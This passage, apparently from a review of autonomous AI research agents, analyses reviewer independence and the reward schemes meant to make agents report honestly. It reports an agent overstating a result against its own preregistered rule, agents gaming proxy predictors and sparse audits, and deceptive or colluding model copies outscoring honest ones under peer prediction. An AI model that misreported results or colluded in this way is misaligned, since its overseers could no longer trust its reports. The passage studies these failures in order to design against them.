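Running code helped less with interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant result as proof that there was no effect. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. One exceeded a usage limit, received thousands of error messages, and plotted them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

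### Were the findings new?

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) summarised the study as finding that agents do more rigorous research than humans but introduce far fewer new concepts. Both claims need some qualification.

The claim about rigour rests on a blind comparison of 202 agent papers with 202 human preprints. On a ten-point scale, the agent papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 0.39 points lower for novelty. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. Two Gemini models scored the papers from their text alone, and the same study found that 21 text-only judge configurations all failed a simple test with scrambled words. Small differences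 in these scores are therefore weak evidence.

The evidence on novelty is stronger in one field, continual learning, where researchers try to teach models new things without making them forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers from major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent studies. Most agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves, without proposing a solution.

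This comparison favours the human papers, because conferences had selected them, partly for novelty, and nobody had selected the agents' studies that way. A fairer comparison would include the papers that the conferences rejected. Still, a gap of 70 percentage points is probably too large for selection alone to explain. Good checking seems to have made these agents' findings more reliable without making them much more original.

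### Checkers that share the author's errors

A second check adds little if the checker makes the same mistakes as the author, which may happen when both are copies of one model. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine model judges shared so many errors that they were worth only about two independent votes. If each judge misses 30% of errors, nine independent judges would all miss a given error about once in 50,000 cases, while two would both miss it 9% of the time.

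Giving an agent a different role doesn't make it independent. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes a protein design team that divided its work among coordinator, executor and reviewer agents. The separate reviewer helped but didn't guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that rules developed for human scientists may not work for agents, partly because agents can reproduce the same systematic errors.

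One remedy is to use a reviewer from another developer. In the system described by Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, a GPT agent chooses a question, carries out the study and writes a paper. A Claude agent then reviews it:

1. The GPT agent records its plans before the experiments that use them, and keeps its data, code and results.
2. It provides one command that regenerates every reported number, table and figure without calling an AI model.
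3. The Claude agent runs this command on a copy of the project and compares the results with the paper.
4. It checks whether the plans came before the results and whether the evidence supports each claim, and looks for earlier work.
5. The GPT agent has two hours to respond and revise the paper.

Fujimura reports all five consecutive studies from the final version of the system, including a pilot. The reviewer reproduced the numbers in every one, so all five papers would have passed if the check had stopped there. But the reviewer also made 40 criticisms, and the most important ones concerned interpretation.

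In one study, the agent tested whether a summary of satellite images, called an embedding, helped to match wetlands with similar water conditions. It had planned control tests with shuffled embeddings, which should not help, but these changed the result as much as the real ones did. The agent had written a rule for this situation in advance, but ignored it in the abstract and presented the improvement. After the review, it wrote that it had not established that the embeddings improved the result. In another study, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results.

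The reviewer found these problems because it had the plans and all the results. A reviewer from the same model family might have found them too, but Fujimura did not test one. The study is therefore better evidence for giving reviewers the full record than for using a different model. Gusev and Bernal Neira also had models from two developers check each other's work, and they think this reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them.

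The five studies took about 49 hours of active work, and the reviews took a little over three. The agent accepted all 40 criticisms at least in part. Two other AI models then reviewed the final papers without seeing the code, data or records, so they could have missed new mistakes in the revisions.

The checking program also needs checking. In one of Gusev and Bernal Neira's projects, agents reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 optimisation problems. A later audit by agents found that their checker had accepted invalid steps. Only 188 of the original certificates passed the audit, and a new attempt certified 203 problems. None of the bounds turned out to be false, but the faulty checker would have approved all 269 however often it was rerun.

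### More results than people can check

Gusev and Bernal Neira told groups of ordinary coding agents to make progress on a field or topic, without giving them any scientific ideas. The four subscriptions they used cost $800 a month in total. Within a few weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 papers (22 of them complete drafts) and eight proposals for laboratory experiments. Reviewing all 53 items would take one person more than seven months at three working days each, which Gusev and Bernal Neira consider short for a careful check. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have reviewed, but they can't yet say how much of the rest is correct or new.

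Other groups have the same problem. *ScientistTwo* reports on 86 generated papers, of which human reviewers read 33. Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite a survey in which Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech questioned 637 British and American scientists. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

One response is to let agents do most of the checking and have experts estimate the agents' error rate by checking a random sample of the claims they accept. If experts check 60 claims and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 5%, because a rate of 5% or more would produce at least one error in about 95% of such samples. This wouldn't have helped Gusev and Bernal Neira much, since 60 checks at three days each would take longer than reviewing all 53 items. But a sample of 60 is just as informative about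 5,000 claims, where it would save decades of work. A new model may make different mistakes, so experts would need to check a new sample whenever the model changes.

### What to check first

When there isn't enough time to check everything, the most useful check is the one that prevents the most harm for its cost. A rough rule is

priority = (chance the claim is wrong × chance the check would reveal it × loss if people act on it) / cost of the check.

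Suppose two claims, one about a drug and one about a software setting, each have a 50% chance of being wrong. People who believe the drug claim will spend $500,000 on a trial, and people who believe the software claim will spend $1,000 on computing. That money is wasted if the claim is wrong. An audit of the log costs $5 and exposes 10% of wrong claims, while a replication costs $50,000 and exposes 80%.

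| Check | Cost | Expected saving, drug claim | Expected saving, software claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log audit | $5 | $25,000 | $50 |
| Replication | $50,000 | $200,000 | $400 |

The log audit is worthwhile for both claims and should come first. Replication is worthwhile only for the drug, even though both claims are equally doubtful. The calculation leaves out the cost of false alarms, which would make the log audit somewhat less worthwhile, especially for the software claim. It also assumes that people would act on the claim if nobody checked it. If everybody already disbelieves a claim, checking it prevents little harm.

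An agent that knows how claims are chosen for checking can be careless with those it expects to go unchecked. Designers should therefore reserve part of the checking budget for claims picked at random, including ones that seem low-stakes or safe. The payment rule should set the size of the penalty for a failed check.

### Testing an agent's hypothesis in the laboratory

In laboratory science, even the first test of a hypothesis needs materials and people. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents made eight experimental proposals that remained untested, while their agents in theoretical fields kept producing results. Ding and colleagues found nine research systems that ran a closed loop, in which results feed back into the next step without human help. Seven of them only reran their own computations, and the one system with an externally validated check inside its loop predated agents built on language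 models.

Researchers have tested a hypothesis from Robin, an agent from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. Robin proposes experiments and analyses the data, while human researchers do the laboratory work. In 2025, Ali Ghareeb and colleagues reported that Robin had suggested a new approach to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The idea was to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Researchers tested several drugs on cultured cells, and Robin used the results to suggest more. One of its suggestions, ripasudil, increased the cells' uptake of debris. Doctors in Japan already prescribed the drug for glaucoma. According to FutureHouse, the project took about two and a half months from idea to paper.

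This is much better evidence than a model's opinion that the idea is promising, because the cells could have failed to respond. But the experiment tested only whether the drug affects cells in a dish. Clinical trials would be needed to find out whether it protects patients' sight. The researchers also tried several drugs, so the result for ripasudil, the best of them, may be inflated. Another laboratory could check this by testing ripasudil alone on new cells.

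Such a replication can take far longer than the original work. In the cancer biology project described earlier, replicating a paper took 197 weeks and cost $52,574 on average. At the pace of the 936-agent study, agents would write about 15,000 papers in that time. The original papers lacked data and details that the replication team needed. An agent can record every step as it works, which should make its work cheaper to replicate.

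Automated laboratories could reduce the work of replication further. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) comes with free software that takes a study from proposal through laboratory measurement to review. A second laboratory with suitable instruments could adapt the software to repeat an experiment with little human work. The laboratory would still need to get the original data and analysis code from the researchers, who provide them on request, and to write its own prompts, because the release doesn't include the original ones.

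Repeating an automated experiment exactly can also repeat its errors. Critics of A-Lab argued that its software had misidentified most of its products. If they were right, a second robot with the same software would probably have misidentified them too, and the replication would have looked like a success. A measurement that distinguishes ordered and disordered forms of a compound would be a better test than repeating the procedure, even if it covered only a few of the compounds.

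## Payment rules for truth that is late, rarely checked or never known

Replication is so expensive that designers can check only a small share of agents' claims. A payment rule can still make weak claims unprofitable, as long as agents can't tell which claims the designer will check. If the truth becomes known only years later, the designer can reward forecasts and settle the payments then. If it never becomes known, the designer can only compare agents' reports with one another.

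### Random audits with a penalty

Suppose an agent earns 1 for every claim it submits. The designer replicates a random 10% of the claims, and the agent loses *F* whenever a replication fails. Replications succeed for 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If a claim has probability *p* of being true, its replication would fail with probability 0.1*p* + 0.95(1 − *p*), which is 0.95 − 0.85*p*. The agent's average earnings from the claim are therefore

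1 − 0.1 × *F* × (0.95 − 0.85*p*).

A claim that is 50% likely to be true would fail 52.5% of the time, so the agent breaks even when 0.0525 × *F* = 1, or *F* ≈ 19. With that penalty, it loses on average from any claim less than 50% likely to be true. A higher threshold needs a larger penalty. This also costs honest agents more, because replications of true claims sometimes fail.

| Deters claims less likely to be true than | Penalty | Average earnings from a claim known to be true |
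|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.8 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 19.0 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 37.0 | 0.63 |

With a 1% audit rate, each penalty would have to be ten times as large.

The 90% success rate for true claims may be too high. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) shows that replications can succeed at a rate below their nominal power, even without p-hacking or publication bias. If only 60% of true claims replicated, a penalty of 19 would deter any claim less than 77% likely to be true, and a claim known to be true would earn only 0.24.

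Altered results can be easier to detect than false findings. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) proposes using secure hardware to certify that a paper's results came from its code. Journals would then catch nearly all altered results, so a modest sanction would be enough to deter tampering. But the hardware would also certify a false finding that the agent had computed honestly.

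### Paying only for audited claims

A researcher who earned 1 may be unable to pay a penalty of 19. The designer can reduce this problem by paying only for audited claims, after the audit, and scaling up those payments. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes this method for markets in which people bet on replications. Each payment is divided by the probability that someone replicates the study, so a 10% chance makes the payment ten times as large.

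The table compares three rules for a claim the agent knows to be true. All three give the same average payment for any given claim. For a claim the agent knows to be false, that average is about −0.81.

| Rule | No audit | Replication succeeds | Replication fails | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every claim | – | 1 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.6 |
| Audit 10%, pay only for those | 0 | 10 | −9 | 0.81 | 3.0 |
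| Pay at once, penalise failures | 1 | 1 | −18 | 0.81 | 1.9 |

Auditing a tenth of the claims and paying ten times as much keeps average pay the same but makes earnings much less predictable. A large company could average this out over many claims, but a single researcher might go years without being paid.

The charge for failure is essential. If the designer paid 10 for each success and charged nothing for failures, a false claim would still earn 0.05 on average. An agent that could write 1,000 false claims for almost nothing would earn about 50.

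### Penalties in training

Bankruptcy doesn't limit the penalty for a model, because the model has no wealth to forfeit and the developer only has to enter −18 as the reward for an attempt. But the penalty affects a model only during training, and the training algorithm has to use it at full size. Some algorithms clip extreme rewards to keep learning stable. If one clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, a claim known to be false would earn 0.81 on average instead of losing 0.81.

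Scaling up the reward for audited claims is often unnecessary in training. If every claim has the same chance of an audit, the developer can train on the audited claims alone. Unlike a person, a model doesn't need compensation for the unaudited work.

A penalty that works on average can fail if the developer keeps only the best-scoring agents. Suppose careful agents submit 10 true claims each, while careless agents submit 50 false ones in the same time. With a penalty of 19, the careless agents lose about 40 points each on average. But out of 1,000 careless agents, about seven will escape every penalty and score 50, while no careful agent can score more than 10. Careless laboratories spread in the same way in the model by Smaldino and McElreath. Developers should therefore average an agent's score over many audits before deciding whether to copy it.

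### Charging for attempts

The audit rule assumes that the agent knows roughly how likely its claim is to be true. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) study a regulator who doesn't know whether a company's drug works, although the company does. The company can pay $10 million for a trial that leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones.

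If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to receive $5 million from a $10 million trial, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to receive $50 million and runs the trial. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective. The larger payoff leads companies to test more ineffective drugs, even though the test is equally strict in both cases.

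In general, a false claim loses money only if

false-positive rate < cost of the trial / prize.

The $1 billion prize therefore requires a false-positive rate below 1%. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) also models how a regulator's threshold affects which companies apply, and checks the model against drug approval data.

This deterrent nearly disappears when an agent re-analyses existing data. At the immigration study's cost of 1.7 cents per model, a $1,000 prize would make testing false hypotheses unprofitable only if the false-positive rate were below 0.0017%, and such a strict test would miss many real effects. The designer could instead keep the 5% test and charge $50 per attempt. An agent that knew its hypotheses were false would then break even on average. If 10% of another agent's hypotheses were true and the test had 80% power, that agent would receive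 an average of $125 per attempt and keep $75 after the fee.

The designer has to count the attempts, though. An agent that secretly ran 20 independent analyses and declared only one would have a 64% chance of a positive result, so it would pay $50 and receive about $640 on average. The system that releases the data should therefore charge the fee, since it can record every analysis.

### Payments based on e-values

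A fixed prize pays the same for barely significant evidence as for overwhelming evidence. Bates and colleagues worked out every payment rule under which ineffective drugs never make a profit on average. Each rule pays the cost of the trial multiplied by an e-value. Since an e-value averages at most 1 when there is no effect, an ineffective drug earns back, on average, at most the cost of its trial.

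With the conversion used earlier, 0.5/√*p*, a $10 million trial would earn $5 million for a p-value of 1, $25 million for 0.04, $50 million for 0.01 and $500 million for 0.0001. A fixed prize for passing a 5% test can also satisfy the rule if it is at most 20 times the trial's cost, or $200 million.

Such a contract can still reward exaggeration. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) considers agents that state the size of an effect before the experiment. Under one standard payment rule, an agent with a real effect always earns more on average by claiming a larger effect. The problem is worse if agents also state how noisy the data will be. If an agent with a useless treatment claims an effect of one standard deviation and understates that standard deviation by 20%, it receives about 1.55 times its costs on average.

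Ramdas designs payments that remove both problems, so an agent with a real effect does best by reporting the effect's true size. The proofs assume the experiment can be verified, and Ramdas considers data manipulation "arguably impossible to handle".

In training, the developer pays for the computing, so the agent has no reason to limit its attempts unless the reward includes their cost. A simple reward is the e-value minus 1 for each attempt, which averages zero or less when there is no effect. But the e-value 0.5/√*p* has infinite variance when there is no effect, so a few lucky runs could dominate training. Capping the e-value at 20 prevents this. The cap lowers the average e-value for false hypotheses by only about 1%, and it limits the extra reward for very strong evidence.

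### Paying for improvement on the consensus

A threshold of 50% discourages an agent from reporting that a neglected drug has a 30% chance of working, even if everyone else puts the chance at 1%. It would be better to let the agent state its probability and, once the truth is known, pay it by a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest expected payment for reporting their real probability.

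The logarithmic score is one such rule. To reward only new information, the designer can subtract the score that the existing consensus would have earned:

payment = ln(agent's probability for what happened / consensus probability for what happened).

Suppose the consensus probability that a claim is true is 10% and an agent reports 60%. If the claim is true, the agent earns ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79. If it is false, the agent earns ln(0.4/0.9) = −0.81. An agent that believes 60% expects to earn 0.75. If it exaggerated and reported 90%, it would expect to earn only 0.44. An agent that agreed with the consensus but reported 60% to appear original would expect to lose 0.55.

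| Consensus | Agent's forecast | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 60% | 1.79 | −0.81 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.01 | −2.30 |

This comes close to the ideal reward, *T* × *N*. An agent earns nothing for repeating or confirming the consensus. To earn a large reward, it must disagree with the consensus and be right. Bayesian surprise, by contrast, rewards a change of belief whether or not the new belief is correct. The scoring rule also rewards an agent for showing that a popular claim is false.

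It doesn't measure importance. If nobody has worked out the last digit of a sum of two forty-digit numbers, the consensus gives each digit a 10% chance. An agent that does the addition earns 2.30, more than it could earn from the neglected drug in the table. So someone has to choose the questions or weight them by importance.

An agent could also try to manipulate the consensus. In a prediction market that uses this score, each trader is paid for improving on the previous forecast. An agent with two accounts could use one to push the forecast from 10% down to 1% and the other to raise it to 60%. If the claim is true, the first account loses 2.30 and the second gains 4.09. The total is 1.79, the same as one account would earn by moving the forecast directly from 10% to 60%, so running many copies of an agent brings no extra money. Lowering the consensus first would work if the designer took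 it from a free survey, where a false forecast costs nothing.

The available verdict is usually a replication, which can be wrong. Liu, Gordon and colleagues describe surrogate scoring rules, which correct for known error rates. With the rates from the audit example, the agent would earn 2.10 if the replication succeeds and lose 0.96 if it fails. The average payoff is 0.9 × 2.10 − 0.1 × 0.96 = 1.79 for a true claim and −0.81 for a false one, the same payoffs the agent would get if the designer knew the truth.

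*Predictive Credit* (2026) applies a similar idea to explanations by measuring how much they improve forecasts of experimental results. If reading an agent's explanation raises the probability a forecaster gives to the correct result from 10% to 60%, the agent could be paid for that improvement.

### How well people and models forecast results

People can predict fairly well whether a finding will replicate. In four projects described by Liu, Gordon and colleagues, prediction markets correctly predicted 73% of 104 replication outcomes. *Predicting replicability* (2021), which pooled the data, found a correlation of 0.58 between market prices and outcomes. The average of participants' survey answers had a correlation of 0.56, so trading added little. In the SCORE programme, where about half of the papers replicated, the best measures from two human forecasting projects were right 76% and 78%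 of the time, according to the Center for Open Science.

The results are not always this good. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69) and concluded that replications are much more informative than forecasts of them.

Automated forecasts have been less reliable. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that SCORE's automated systems partly matched human judgements but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't. An agent rewarded by such a system could learn to produce claims that experts find plausible, whether or not they are true.

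A later competition had better results. It scored forecasts by their average squared error, called the Brier score. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, none of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round. All 15 did in the second, but only eight of 15 did in the third, when the claims came from a different replication project. Even then, 61% of the claims the models rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% of those in the bottom fifth. These figures somewhat overstate the teams' performance because they use each team's best model. The third round also had only 41 claims.

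Laboratory results are harder to forecast. In *SciPredict* (2026), human experts predicted about 20% of outcomes in the natural sciences correctly, and some models did slightly better. But the experts could tell which questions they were likely to get right. They correctly answered about 80% of the questions they considered predictable and 5% of those they considered impossible to answer without an experiment. The models couldn't make this distinction, and the logarithmic score severely penalizes confident mistakes. Newer models may do better. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tests models including GPT-6 Astra on 116 tasks and hides each outcome until the model has committed to a prediction.

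Even imperfect forecasts can help a designer decide what to test. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments. The simulated participants responded to the treatments in the same direction as people did, though such simulations can get the size of an effect wrong. The researchers recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on real groups.

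### Payment that has to wait

When a finding can only be confirmed later, the simplest way to reward people and companies is to delay payment until then. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose holding back part of the income from a discovery until an independent laboratory has replicated it, and paying that laboratory a bounty for the work. They also recommend assigning laboratories at random and hiding the claimant's identity, because a laboratory could otherwise agree with the claimant to confirm a false result and split the money.

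For discoveries that take decades to prove useful, Tomašev and colleagues suggest retroactive funding, arguing that it is easier to agree on what was valuable than to predict what will be. Agents would receive certificates that entitle them to a share of any later reward, and investors could buy the certificates to fund the research now. Agents might then flood the market with vague ideas, hoping that one pays off. There is also no good measure of what turned out to be valuable, so payment might again depend on citations.

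Delayed rewards can work in principle even for agents that care only about money. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (2020) shows that a designer can reward reports that later findings confirm, provided the evidence remains available, as it does with a mathematical proof or a repeatable experiment.

However, people may lose interest if they have to wait for payment. The replications in SCORE took about a year, so Liu, Gordon and colleagues awarded monthly prizes based on surrogate scores estimated from everyone's forecasts. Participation rose after the prizes began. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes another market in which the replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices instead.

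A developer can't wait 197 weeks for each training update. One solution is to train on old questions whose answers are known but were not in the model's training data. Another is to train a second model to predict the verdict and use its prediction as the reward. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a small model to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark, and it was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

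This prediction becomes a proxy that the agent can exploit, like a reward based on predicted citations. Suppose the predictor approves 75% of true claims and 25% of false ones, and 10% of the agent's claims are true. A quarter of the approved claims are then true. If the agent can reword each claim up to four times, and each version has an independent chance of approval, the predictor will eventually approve 76% of the false claims. Only 13% of the approved claims are then true, compared with 10% of all the agent's claims.

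The designer can correct the reward once the truth is known. If the predictor gives a claim a 60% chance of being true, the agent receives 0.6 now, then gains 0.4 if the claim proves true or loses the 0.6 if it proves false. The total is 1 or 0 whatever the prediction, so an agent that fools the predictor gets more of its reward early but no more in total. This works for a company that will still exist when the verdict arrives, but a model may be gone by then, and its successor may already have inherited its habits. The developer can still use late verdicts to retrain the predictor and add the old claims, with their corrected rewards, to the successor's training data.

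### Paying for agreement when no verdict will come

The claim about vitamins and heart attacks may never be settled. For such cases, economists have designed several schemes that reward honest reports by comparing them with other people's.

In peer prediction, an agent is paid according to how well its report helps to predict another agent's report. One version uses a separate predictor and pays

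ln(probability of the other report, given the agent's report / probability of the other report without it).

Suppose half of all claims are sound, and two reviewers independently judge each claim correctly 80% of the time. If one thinks a claim is sound, the other will agree 68% of the time. Each reviewer earns ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 when their reports match and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 when they conflict. An honest reviewer earns 0.07 on average, one who always says "sound" loses 0.07, and one who always lies loses 0.21. Reporting honestly earns the most as long as the other reviewer is honest.

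The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a forecast of how others will answer. It rewards accurate forecasts and answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% of reviewers call a claim sound and the average forecast was 15%, those reviewers earn about ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 for their answers, and the others earn ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. The idea is that people who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do, so their real opinion is the one most likely to be surprisingly common.

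*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can pay agents without knowing the outcome. Agents make forecasts in turn, seeing all earlier ones, and the market has a fixed chance of closing after each forecast. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and the others are scored against the final forecast as if it were the truth. If the final forecast is 80%, an agent that had raised the forecast from 10% to 60% earns 0.8 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.4/0.9) = 1.27.

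Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are an equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain by lying if the others are honest. They assume that the agents start from the same beliefs and that the errors in each agent's information are independent of the errors in the others' information.

These methods reward honest opinions, which may still be wrong. They can also penalise someone who is right when everyone else is wrong. In the self-resolving market, a discoverer profits only by convincing later forecasters. If Dan Shechtman had put the chance of quasicrystals at 60% when everyone else said 10%, and later forecasters had ignored the evidence, he would have lost 0.55.

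### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used peer prediction to train language models. The training rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model, previously trained to give deceptive answers, for answers that helped a 135-million-parameter model predict other answers to the same question. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the smaller model never saw the correct answers. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well.

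The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The questions had known answers, so the experiment doesn't show that peer prediction can identify new discoveries.

Qiu and colleagues then tested groups of four copies of one model, telling some of them to deceive. A single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored better. With a much smaller predictor, honest copies generally still scored better, so deceptive majorities don't always have the advantage. The theory covers only agents that deceive on their own, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

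### Copies that make the same error

Copies of one model can defeat these schemes without any intention to deceive. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

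The table applies this to the two reviewers who are each wrong 20% of the time. It also shows what they would earn under peer prediction if the predictor were given their true rate of agreement. The two middle correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured with one method of reading models' internal states.

| Reviewers | Error correlation | Both wrong | Average payment each |
|---|---|---|---|
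| Independent | 0 | 4% | 0.07 |
| Models from different families | 0.26 | 8% | 0.15 |
| Models from one family | 0.36 | 10% | 0.19 |
| Copies that always agree | 1 | 20% | 0.69 |

The copies are no more accurate than the independent reviewers, but they earn about ten times as much. They also receive the full 0.69 each time they share an error. Training on this reward would favour whatever makes copies agree, which might be the truth or a shared misconception. A self-resolving market among copies has the same weakness, because the final forecaster has no independent information.

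Copies could also agree on purpose without communicating. Each could call a claim sound if its title has an even number of words, and expect the others to choose the same rule. If the predictor still treated reviewers as independent and honest, each match would earn 0.31, more than four times the average for honest reviewing. This would stop working once the predictor learned the rule.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and found that two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another method of reading the models, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers were false. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*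 (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A designer can detect some shared errors without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both reject the true statement and accept the false one, the test misses their shared error because their answers are consistent. Penalising contradictions in training could therefore teach models to be consistently wrong.

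A better safeguard is to mix in questions that the designer can answer, without telling the agents which ones. Copies that share a misconception would score badly on some of them. This turns peer prediction back into a random audit, and it helps only if the models make similar mistakes on these questions and on the ones nobody can answer. Designers can also give each agent different data. Ten copies that each study a different hospital have partly independent evidence, although all ten may still overlook exercise.

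### Funding research before the results are known

Another option is to fund the research before anyone knows the result, so that the agent gains nothing from a positive finding, as with registered reports. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes such a system for about ten thousand AI agents, which work in groups under a few hundred lead agents. A human announces a topic and a budget, and the lead agents decide whether to propose a project. Three model judges assess whether the method supports the claim, whether the work is worth its cost and whether it is bold enough. The best proposals receive computing time.

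Agents can also apply for funding to replicate or refute earlier work, and laboratories don't lose any of their computing budget for negative results. In one case, a laboratory reported a way to train language models to the same quality with about 30% less computing. Several other laboratories tested the underlying claim and didn't all agree, so the human in charge opened a new call to settle it. The system therefore funded a dispute that rewarding positive findings would have discouraged.

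When funding is awarded in advance, agents compete on proposals instead of results. One small call attracted close to a hundred proposals, because agents can write them with very little effort. Asaria and colleagues suggest an application fee, a limit per laboratory or a quick first screening. Without such limits, an agent could submit many versions of one proposal and win through random errors in the judging. Judges can also favour safe work. The judge assessing boldness gave scores about 12 points lower than the other judges did on a 100-point scale. Asaria and colleagues don't yet know whether the proposals were timid or the judge was too harsh.

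A grant gives an agent computing time, but it works as a reward and changes the agent's behaviour only if the developer trains on funding decisions or keeps the agents that win grants. Either method would produce agents that are good at writing proposals. If the grant is the same whatever the outcome, the agent also has no reason to do the experiment carefully.

A designer could therefore combine a grant with a scoring rule. The agent would receive computing time for a good plan and commit to a forecast before running the experiment. It would earn one reward for carrying out the plan and reporting it accurately, which the designer can check from the log. It would earn a second after an independent replication, based on how accurate the forecast was. If the forecast were scored against the agent's own result instead, the agent could earn the second reward by adjusting the data.
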